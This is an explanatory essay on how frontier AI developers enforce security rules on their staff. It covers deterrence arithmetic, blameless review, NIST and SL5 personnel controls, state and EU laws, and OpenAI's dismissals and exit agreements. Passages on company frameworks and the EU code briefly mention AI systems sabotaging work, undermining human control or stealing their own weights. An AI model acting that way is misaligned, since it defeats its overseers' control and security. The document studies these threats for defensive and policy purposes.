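# Incentives and consequences for security compliance among frontier AI developers' staff

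## What security duties AI staff have and what can follow from a breach

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Their employees and contractors work with software and know-how that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want. The companies therefore impose security duties, which are rules that staff must follow to protect systems or information, such as using only approved access or reporting a breach. Software can enforce some of these rules by itself, but the companies rely on staff choosing to follow the rest. That choice depends partly on how burdensome the rules are and what happens to staff who are caught breaking them.

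Companies publish descriptions of their access systems but keep personnel files private, so their security controls are fairly well documented while their disciplinary practices are not. It therefore matters whether a claim comes from a company's own statement, from journalists citing unnamed staff, or from inference. A company that has published no penalties may still have many.

### The assets and the people who handle them

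The best-known asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that a thief who copied the weights could run the model on outside machines, without the company's monitoring and safeguards.

Training methods are harder to protect than model weights, which can stay on a few guarded servers. Methods are recorded in code, documents and chat messages, and staff who know them can reveal them in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, illustrates their value. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

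Unreleased models are worth protecting even from people who never obtain the weights, because using one gives a person abilities that the company has not yet decided to release. Company plans, such as launch dates and research priorities, are ordinary trade secrets.

Researchers, the engineers who run the computing clusters, security staff, executives and contractors all handle some of this. Anthropic calls those with the most access "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the threat from these people outside the scope of its protections for weights, saying that defending against them would take more security investment than it had so far achieved. Technical controls are therefore least able to stop the employees who could do the most damage, and with them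 a company depends more heavily on vetting, loyalty and the prospect of consequences.

### The usual duties

The published rules and recommendations overlap a good deal, and most of them come down to this list:

- Use only approved access. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, the developers' industry body recommends "least privilege": each person gets the minimum access that the job requires.
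- Get a second person's authorisation for the riskiest actions. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and obtain another person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.
- Keep to what you need to know, and keep it to yourself. This covers files and also talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count employees who let something slip in casual conversation or a conference presentation among the major risks, and one that technical controls alone cannot address.
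- Work on approved devices. Anthropic lets only pre-approved software run on staff devices and lets only company-managed devices log in to systems that hold weights. Privileged cloud accounts require a fresh login every hour.
- Report breaches and suspicious behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum recommends procedures that bring incidents promptly to the right people, and training that encourages colleagues to hold each other to account.

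Staff can also report the company itself when they believe it is breaking its rules. Anthropic has a policy that lets staff report departures from its safety commitments and forbids retaliation, and in 2026 it added a way for employees to make informal inquiries before reporting.

These duties differ in how much they leave to the individual. An engineer cannot easily approve her own request for the model weights, because the system requires a second person's approval. No such check applies to what she says about her work at a dinner party.

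### How the rules tightened after 2024

In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) published an unflattering account of security habits at the leading labs. Its source was Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies and had interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, in coordination with the State Department. Jeremie Harris, the firm's chief executive, described staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks and working there. Others ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. One lab's security official had reportedly told a worker not to worry about Chinese theft, since no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. (A competent thief would presumably not advertise.)

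Gladstone protected its sources by not saying which labs had which problems, so readers cannot check the stories or tell how common the habits were. The State Department said that the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The account suggests that some staff at some labs treated security casually in 2024.

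The controls have tightened a good deal since. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had overhauled its internal security. SiliconANGLE's summary of that report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), says OpenAI was using "tenting", which restricted information about a project to people the company had admitted to it. Staff working on the model later released as o1 could discuss it only with others who had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI also vetted staff more strictly, and that the changes accelerated in January 2025, when the Chinese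 company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI denied that it was reacting to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

This account of Anthropic's changes relies on the company's own statements. In May 2025 it reported more than 100 new security controls and said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work,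 which gave people who preferred building products an incentive to finish the security work properly.

Using a work laptop in a café is less worrying if the laptop can run only approved software and cannot access the model weights without a second person's consent. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether staff attitudes have changed as much as the controls have.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a system could withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, and Level 2 stops opportunistic professionals. Level 3 is meant to hold against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first draft standard for it. The 2026 newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at about Level 3.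 That seems too high for protection against insiders, given whom Anthropic left out of scope in February. Staff would also face far stricter requirements at the higher levels. For protecting training methods at Levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list government-standard vetting, isolated facilities, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and deliberate breaches

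The personnel security paper *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. It ranks insiders on a scale from unwitting to deliberate. Dividing that scale into three parts helps when considering rewards and punishments.

A mistake is an unintended error. For example, a researcher might send an internal document to the wrong address because the email program autocompleted the name.

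Someone takes a shortcut when they knowingly break a rule for convenience. For example, an engineer who knows that code must stay on her company laptop might copy some to her own computer so that she can work at the weekend.

A deliberate breach is intentional theft, misuse or disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work.

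All three can look the same in a log. A file may be on a personal laptop because of an automatic backup, a weekend deadline or a job offer from a competitor. The log records the copy but not the motive, so somebody has to ask why the file was copied before anybody decides on a penalty. Vetting new hires does not remove the problem either. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders became active only after they had joined.

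### Consequences and rewards

A sanction is a penalty imposed on a person for a breach. The mildest response, in which a manager or the security team explains what went wrong and coaches the person, is hardly a sanction. The next is loss of access, which can be protective as well as punitive and may be a serious penalty if the person's project depends on that access. A company can also reduce a bonus, hold back a promotion, or dismiss the person. It can sue over a broken confidentiality agreement or a stolen trade secret, in which case a court decides. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and the company does not control that decision.

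Coaching and better tools are usually the sensible response to mistakes. Lawsuits and prosecution should be reserved for deliberate breaches. Employers have the most discretion when staff take shortcuts, and these are the cases where staff are least able to predict the consequences.

Rewards get less attention. A manager can praise someone who reports a weakness, count careful security work towards promotion, or pay a bonus for it. Anthropic already pays outside researchers substantial sums for finding ways around its models' safeguards, and says this brings in discoveries that people might otherwise have sold or left unreported. The same reasoning would apply to an employee who notices that a colleague's access was never switched off. The document that describes these payments doesn't mention similar ones for staff, though Anthropic may still offer them.

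### When a penalty deters

Even staff who want their company to succeed can have reason to take security shortcuts, so the company needs to penalize shortcuts. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its AI system, and that it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not. Much the same is true of individual staff. An engineer who takes code home can finish her work over the weekend, but if the code leaks, nearly all the harm falls on other people. A sanction makes her bear some of the consequences.

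Deterrence means preventing breaches through the expected penalty. In its simplest form, a shortcut is deterred when:

chance of detection × chance of sanction × loss > benefit of the shortcut

The chance of sanction is the chance that the company acts on a breach it has noticed. The loss is the total harm the sanction does to the person's finances, reputation and prospects. The benefit of a breach is mostly saved time and trouble.

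Suppose, using invented numbers, that copying the code saves the engineer with the weekend deadline three hours, which she values at $300. The company notices one in a hundred such copies and punishes half of those it notices by withholding a $20,000 bonus.

| Invented case | Chance of detection | Chance of sanction | Loss | Expected cost | Benefit | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 50% | $20,000 | $100 | $300 | No |
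| Penalty tripled | 1% | 20% | $60,000 | $120 | $300 | No |
| Detection raised | 20% | 50% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $300 | Yes |
| Easier secure route | 1% | 50% | $20,000 | $100 | $25 | Yes |

Arithmetically, tripling the penalty raises the expected cost of a breach as much as tripling the chance of detection. The second row comes out badly because managers are assumed to be less willing to take $60,000 from a good engineer over a weekend's convenience, which lowers the chance of sanction from 50% to 20%. Even without that drop, the expected cost would only have reached $300, which is break-even. There is also more room to raise the chance of detection, which starts at 1%, than the penalty, since an employer cannot do much worse than dismiss someone and sue.

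Anthropic is trying to raise the chance of detecting breaches. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, sets a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027 and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, among other things. To be deterred, staff also have to know about the monitoring and believe that it works, because people weigh the risk they perceive.

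Companies can most easily neglect the last row of the table. Suppose the company gives the engineer a secure way to work from home that takes her only fifteen minutes longer than copying the code. The shortcut is now worth $25, and the weak penalty that failed at the start is enough to deter her. When security slows honest work, the shortcut becomes more valuable. People at OpenAI told the Financial Times that tenting had slowed work at first. One of them, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, recalled that "you either had everything or nothing", and said that OpenAI later gave more people access to only the things they needed. The first arrangement probably made shortcuts more tempting than the second, though this is an inference and not something anyone reported.

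The formula leaves out how soon a penalty comes, and a penalty that comes in a year probably deters people less than one that comes next week. It also assumes that people calculate, which experiments on employees can test. It poorly describes a spy who is being threatened by a foreign government, and it doesn't apply to mistakes because people don't choose to make them.

### Why punishing mistakes can backfire

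An employee can still choose whether to report a mistake. Suppose he types his password into a fake login page and realises it a minute later, when nobody else knows. With the invented numbers from the third row, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $2,000, since the company has a 20% chance of finding out. Reporting the mistake makes detection certain and raises the expected cost to $10,000. Honesty therefore costs him an extra $8,000 on average, and a harsher penalty would increase that amount. Meanwhile, the longer the employee keeps quiet, the longer the attacker has a working password.

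The obvious remedy is to stop punishing people for honest errors, especially those they report themselves. A blameless review looks for what in the system allowed an error and does not punish the person who made it. In the password case, the reviewers would ask how the fake page reached the employee and why a password alone was enough to get in. One good fix is a hardware key that does not work on the wrong site, which also protects other tired employees.

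Blamelessness alone is not enough, because someone who sells model weights should be punished. Just culture is the wider policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing reckless or deliberate breaches. Shortcuts are harder to classify than honest mistakes or thefts, and a common test is whether a competent colleague in the same position would have done the same. If half the team takes code home at weekends because the approved route is unusable, punishing the one engineer the company caught mostly teaches the others to hide it. If she had a workable route, had been warned before, and took model weights, it is much harder to argue that she was not reckless.

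A promise of blameless review works only if staff believe it. If a company makes that promise and then dismisses someone who admitted an honest mistake, few others are likely to come forward.

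## What standards, laws and company policies say about enforcing security on staff

Staff are more likely to trust a disciplinary process if the company wrote it down before anybody broke a rule. The US government's standard requirement for such a process is control PS-8, "Personnel Sanctions", in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

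PS-8 requires an organisation to have a formal sanctions process for people who fail to comply with its security and privacy policies. When the organisation starts that process against an employee, it must also notify people it has chosen, within a deadline it has set, and tell them who faces the sanction and why.

NIST leaves nearly everything else to the employer. Sanctions must comply with the law, and the employer describes the process in the access agreements that staff sign and consults its lawyers. PS-8 sets no penalties and does not distinguish mistakes from shortcuts or deliberate breaches. A company could satisfy it by dismissing everyone who clicked on a phishing link, or by sending a written reprimand to someone who stole model weights. The rule is stricter for contractors with US security clearances, which must have a graduated scale of discipline.

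FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, includes PS-8 in three of its baseline classes. Cloudaware's *PS-8 Personnel Sanctions (L)(M)(H)*, a software vendor's copy of the requirement, requires the company to notify its information system security officer within 24 hours of opening a disciplinary case. FedRAMP's official page, *Personnel Security (PS)*, specifies neither the recipient nor the deadline. Quick notice lets the security team watch or restrict the account of someone who has just learned that they may lose their job. It does little to make penalties swift, because a company could wait six months after a breach to open a case and still meet the deadline.

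A related control, PL-4, requires the organisation to get a documented acknowledgment from people, before giving them access, that they have read and understood its rules of behaviour and agree to follow them. Ticking an electronic box is enough. The acknowledgment helps an employer prove later that it warned staff, but it is weak evidence that they remember the rules.

### The five staff tiers in the SL5 draft

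The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft, adapts NIST's controls to help AI companies withstand attacks by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published the draft. Its acknowledged contributors include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but their help does not commit their employers to the standard. Adoption is voluntary, and the task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to do so.

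Four of the draft's controls deal mainly with staff. Under PS-2, a company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels based on the position's access to the most sensitive models and infrastructure. The levels run from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of model weights. A separate framework document defines the levels in between. The company reviews the assignments every year and whenever a job changes significantly.

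PS-3 covers screening. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that the US government uses for background investigations, and the company checks it against sources that private employers may lawfully use. PS-6 covers access agreements, which add obligations as the tiers rise:

| Tier | Screening | Obligations in the access agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
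| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and references | Adds acknowledgment of two-person approval and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company |

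Top-tier staff repeat their screening only five months sooner than bottom-tier staff, so most of the extra scrutiny comes from the interviews and closer monitoring. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even then two authorised people must be present. A SenL-4 engineer needs a SenL-5 escort, who logs what the engineer does there.

The duties in the higher tiers extend well into staff's private lives and create new ways to break a rule. Breaches can range from mistakes, such as a researcher forgetting to report a conference trip, to deliberate acts, such as concealing a second job with a competitor. As a company adds such duties, it should expect more minor breaches, which makes a graduated response more important. Restrictions that apply after someone leaves are especially hard to enforce, because the company can no longer dismiss the person or take away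 access.

The fourth control, PM-12, requires an insider threat programme that brings together information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. Monitoring consists of periodic criminal checks and account audits at the bottom two tiers, and intensive monitoring of the person's work on restricted systems at SenL-5. NIST also recommends using personnel records, since long-running disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often come before some kinds of insider crime, but warns that this raises serious privacy concerns.

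When warning signs appear, the programme can suspend a person's access. Of these four controls, this is the closest to a sanction, although the person may have done nothing wrong. If staff see a colleague lose access after an argument with a manager, they will probably become more careful about what they tell human resources. A company could limit the harm by reviewing suspensions quickly and keeping them out of performance reviews.

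Privacy law may also limit the monitoring. The drafters leave open whether companies can carry it out in states with restrictive privacy laws, such as Illinois and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. They have also not settled how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard.

### Why the draft has no entry for sanctions

The personnel section of the March draft has no entry for PS-8. It would be a mistake to conclude that the drafters rejected sanctions. The document is an overlay, meaning a list of additions to NIST's catalogue that leaves the underlying requirements in place. It is also a partial overlay. It covers measures that companies must plan years in advance, such as constructing secure buildings and ordering special hardware, and a company can write a disciplinary policy in weeks. (Getting staff to trust the policy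 may take longer.)

The complete version of the standard is supposed to build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP's requirements for high-security systems. Cloudaware lists PS-8 among those requirements, so a company that followed the complete version would presumably need a formal sanctions process.

A working copy of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, updated on 4 June 2026, is still numbered version 0.1 and has 43 controls. It still focuses on facilities, hardware and workforce measures that need years of preparation, so PS-8 would fit poorly there too. More detail on sanctions would fit more naturally in PS-6, since NIST expects employers to describe their sanctions in access agreements.

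PS-8 offers no guidance, though, on whether penalties should vary between the SL5 draft's five levels of trust. Suppose a SenL-5 custodian and a SenL-1 recruiter both lend a colleague their login. The custodian has endangered far more and has signed a stricter agreement, which is a good argument for a harsher penalty. But the company also most needs to hear about mistakes from its custodians, and they will be slower to report one if they expect severe treatment. It is probably sensible to be stricter with custodians over shortcuts and deliberate breaches, while giving staff at every level the same protection for honest mistakes.

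### What the companies' frameworks cover

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they watch for and the safeguards they promise. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reflect two threats from models used inside the company: an AI system that misbehaves, and an insider who misuses or steals a model.

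Of the cited passages, the one from OpenAI's framework addresses people most directly. It calls for safeguards that withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". The passage from Anthropic's framework concerns sabotage by AI systems, and the one from Google DeepMind's concerns internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.

These commitments cover safeguards but do not specify the consequences for an employee who bypasses one, which could range from a conversation to dismissal. Employers normally put disciplinary rules in contracts and staff handbooks, so a public framework is weak evidence either way about how a company disciplines its staff. Anthropic's policy on reporting non-compliance, mentioned earlier, concerns breaches by the company, so it constrains managers more than engineers.

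### Laws that put the duty on companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers to write and publish a framework, with redactions where necessary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both laws cover models that a company uses only internally. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from that use, and report on the risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours when people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

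Neither law sets a minimum standard for a company's plan, but both require the company to follow the plan it describes. This gives companies a reason to be vague about discipline, because a promise of "appropriate action" is almost impossible to break. A company that publishes a more specific promise, such as to investigate every unauthorised copy of its code within a week, may break the law if it takes two.

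The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by signing and following the accompanying General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or by other means. The code covers insiders more explicitly than the American laws do. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including a model stealing its own weights, and must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. They must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity.

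The code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. According to METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the code defines this as going "beyond best practice". US government baselines already include a formal sanctions process, so a signatory without one would have some trouble claiming to go beyond best practice. A regulator may read the code differently, and this argument doesn't establish how severe the sanctions should be.

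The duties described here fall on the company. An engineer who takes code home breaks her employer's rule, and her employer may then be breaking a law. Whistleblower provisions also affect staff directly, but by protecting people who report problems rather than punishing violations.

### How a company's penalty could reach an employee

Suppose a company promises in its framework that a second person will review every request for access to the model weights. Two engineers in a hurry agree to approve each other's requests without reading them. The system still records two approvals every time, but nobody is reviewing their requests, so the company is no longer following its framework. A regulator finds out and fines the company $1 million.

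The fine itself costs the engineers almost nothing. To use invented numbers, if the company is worth $500 billion and an engineer owns $5 million of its shares, her part of the fine is $10. The time she saved by skipping her first review was probably worth more than that. A leak could cost her much more, since a 1% fall in the share price would take $50,000 off her holding. But most shortcuts don't lead to a leak, and the same fall would cost her colleagues money however careful they had been.

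The fine therefore changes her behaviour mainly if the company passes the consequences on to her. Managers could discipline her, reduce her bonus, or take away her right to approve requests. These sanctions are easier to justify if she signed an access agreement that described them, which is why PS-8 and PS-6 are useful in practice. Executives who have to explain the fine to the board may also start to care about a control they had ignored, which could affect many more staff than disciplining one person.

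This can go wrong in two ways. The company may want somebody to blame, and punish the two people the regulator caught for a habit that half the department shared. Or managers may prefer not to know about violations. If the company must report any violation it discovers, it has the same reason to keep quiet as the employee who typed his password into a fake login page. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating companies more leniently when they find and report their own violations.

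### Telling regulators about staff violations

Regulators can judge a company's enforcement better if they know how often staff break the rules. In their April 2026 guide, Delaney and colleagues propose that developers include this in the risk reports they write about internal AI use. They sort the evidence on insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Under motive, they recommend that a company report:

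- How it checks people's backgrounds before hiring them for high-risk roles.
- Any instances of employees or contractors disregarding or violating security protocols, whether or not anyone established malicious intent.
- How it flags, reviews and responds to concerning behaviour, with totals such as the number of people flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allow.

The second item is broad enough to cover mistakes and shortcuts as well as theft. Under "opportunity", they add any security breaches and the company's response. They want this material to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing a company's defences would help an insider evade them. They acknowledge that some of their recommendations, particularly on insiders, exceed both the legal minimum and current industry practice.

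Deterrence gets much less attention. The guide counts strong deterrence as evidence of safety, along with thorough vetting and few flagged people, but none of the items it lists measures deterrence. A company could complete the section on motive without revealing whether anyone has ever lost a bonus over a breach.

The count of flagged people is also hard to interpret. If staff at one company take 1,000 shortcuts in a year and the company notices 1% of them, it reports 10. If staff at a second company take 200 and the company notices 20%, it reports 40. The second company looks four times worse, although its staff broke the rules a fifth as often. If regulators reward low counts, the easiest way for a company to improve its count is to stop looking for shortcuts.

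It would help if companies also reported how each violation came to light, separating those that staff reported themselves from those that monitoring caught, and what happened to the person afterwards. They could also report how many staged breaches their monitoring detects, because a low count of real violations is much stronger evidence of compliance when a company catches most of the staged ones. The guide already recommends security tests that simulate insiders, so a company could produce this figure from tests it should already be running.

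### Government help with vetting

The SL5 Task Force doubts that companies can vet staff well enough on their own to stop the most capable states. The June working copy of its *Personnel Screening* describes two ways to screen people with unescorted access to model weights. A company could partner with the government and rely on official investigations and decisions, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Or it could use the SenL tiers, which it can introduce without the government but which would be much more effective with official information.

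The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, took a small step towards the first path. It directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. Their 120-day deadline was 3 October 2026. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, threat intelligence sharing and joint security exercises. Companies can therefore decline to take part, and agencies can form partnerships that offer no help with vetting.

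The memorandum does not specify what the assistance would be, and its effect on staff incentives would depend on the details. Staff would face no new penalty if an agency only checked names against its records and warned the company about suspected spies. If the agency granted security clearances, staff could also lose their clearance, a penalty their employer does not control. Neither measure would do much to stop an engineer with a clean record from taking code home for the weekend.

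*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. Its priorities include vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities, but this is not among the ten areas that scored highest for importance. A national strategy to deter foreign governments from theft or sabotage ranked first.

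## Dismissals at OpenAI and the dispute over retaliation

Real cases are better evidence of what a company punishes than its written rules, and several have become public at OpenAI. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. In February 2026 news emerged that it had dismissed another employee for using company secrets to place bets. In 2024 it also withdrew exit terms that had threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity (shares or share-like units they had already earned).

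A company that can punish staff for disclosing secrets can use the same power against staff who criticise it or raise concerns. That is retaliation, but outsiders may not be able to tell it apart from security discipline.

### Two researchers accused of leaking

In April 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Izmailov had worked on that team before moving to reasoning research. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. The Decoder speculated about a link to an earlier leak, but its only evidence was that the men's areas of work seemed to fit.

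Little more is public about Izmailov. Aschenbrenner gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises it.

By his account, the dispute began when he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research methods. He showed it to a few colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning.

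OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later, over a different document. He had written about preparedness, safety and security measures and shared the text with some outside researchers. OpenAI told him it contained sensitive information, and pointed to a line about planning for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027–2028. He says that he had removed anything sensitive, that staff routinely shared such documents at the time, and that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline. He also says the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo.

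OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but in July 2024 a company spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint about the document and still have punished Aschenbrenner more harshly because of the memo. He alleges this himself, saying that the document alone would have earned him a warning. The allegation rests on his own account of the warning and the dismissal. To check it, an outsider would need to see the document, know what his colleagues were sending to outside researchers, and have a record of what OpenAI told him when it dismissed him.

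The dispute can affect staff who are unsure which side is right. An engineer who thinks there is a 30% chance that Aschenbrenner is right has a good reason not to take a security problem to the board. That is bad for security because the board is one of the few bodies that can overrule executives who spend too little on it.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the exit documents OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign. Under the terms of one termination letter, they had to sign a release of claims, which gives up the right to sue, within 60 days or lose their vested units. Some people had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

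The exit papers also included confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. According to Piper's report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, these barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

OpenAI could penalise former employees for refusing to sign the agreement, mentioning it, or criticising the company, even if they had not breached security. A former employee could have lost millions of dollars for criticising a product launch based only on what he had read in a newspaper. Because people who signed could not discuss the terms, they could not easily warn others who were deciding whether to join or leave.

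Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million in their opinion piece *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but a threat can deter people even if nobody carries it out. If a former employee with $2 million of equity thought there was a 5% chance that OpenAI would enforce the terms over a critical interview, giving the interview would have had an expected cost of $100,000. OpenAI would also have been almost certain to notice the interview, whereas it might never notice an engineer copying code to her own laptop. The exit terms therefore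 probably deterred public criticism much more effectively than most sanctions deter security shortcuts.

Altman also apologised and said, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then obtained documents containing clawback provisions, some of which reportedly bore the signatures of Altman and two other senior managers. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it makes it harder to dismiss the terms as a lawyer's addition that management hadn't noticed.

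OpenAI withdrew the terms within weeks. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard exit papers. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the agreements they had signed.

Some staff also remained worried about ordinary confidentiality duties. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

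Threatening to cancel equity can be acceptable. A company could write a clause that cancels someone's shares only after a court finds that they stole trade secrets, which would penalize deliberate breaches without punishing critics. After the 2024 episode, though, staff would have good reason to read any new equity clause carefully.

### The employee who bet on company secrets

A much simpler case became public in February 2026, when Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an unnamed employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. According to Gizmodo's summary of Wired's report, the dismissal followed an internal investigation. OpenAI also reminded staff that they may not use confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". The Information also covered the dismissal.

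Nobody has plausibly described these bets as a warning to the public. The rule would have covered them even if it had never mentioned prediction markets, and the employee stood to make money from information that belonged to the company. OpenAI also reminded everyone of the rule at the same time, which made the penalty a stronger deterrent.

The bets may also have done wider harm. Anyone watching the market can infer from a well-timed wager on a launch date that somebody probably has inside information. An employee who wants to profit from betting also has a reason to look at plans he doesn't need to see for his job.

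Wired cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, that suggests other people may have done the same. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (the accounts that hold a user's cryptocurrency) as likely to reflect inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video generator, Sora.

It is tempting to divide one dismissal by 60 wallets and conclude that OpenAI catches fewer than 2% of offenders. This would be a mistake, for several reasons:

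- One person can open many wallets. If five employees owned all 60 and OpenAI dismissed one of them, it caught 20%.
- Some of the flagged bettors may never have worked at OpenAI. Contractors, business partners and friends of employees can also learn a launch date.
- Some may simply have been lucky. Suppose 10,000 outsiders bet on OpenAI's launches, and the analysis wrongly flags one in 200. That alone would produce 50 suspicious wallets.
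- The analysis can also miss people. An employee who makes one small bet and loses it will not look suspicious at all.
- OpenAI may have warned or dismissed others without announcing it, and the employee it did dismiss may not own any of the 60 wallets.

The true rate could be far below 2% or far above it. Estimating it would require matching wallets to people and people to disciplinary records. An exchange that knows its customers can match accounts to people. When the prediction market Kalshi examined one account with "near-perfect" success on about $4,000 of trades, it traced the account to a video editor working for the YouTube star MrBeast. Pollard (2026) reported in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee* that the editor's company then dismissed the editor. If employers can count on help like this, staff who bet under their own names are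 much more likely to be detected.

Meta, by comparison, told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and that it expected to dismiss more. Announcing a number probably deters more people than a rumour about one unnamed colleague. But 20 dismissals could mean that Meta is good at catching leakers or that it has many of them. The figure is also hard to compare with dismissals at OpenAI, because Meta has far more employees and most of them don't build AI models.

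### Telling discipline from retaliation

An observer without access to personnel files can still look for a written rule, equal treatment, independent review and suspicious timing.

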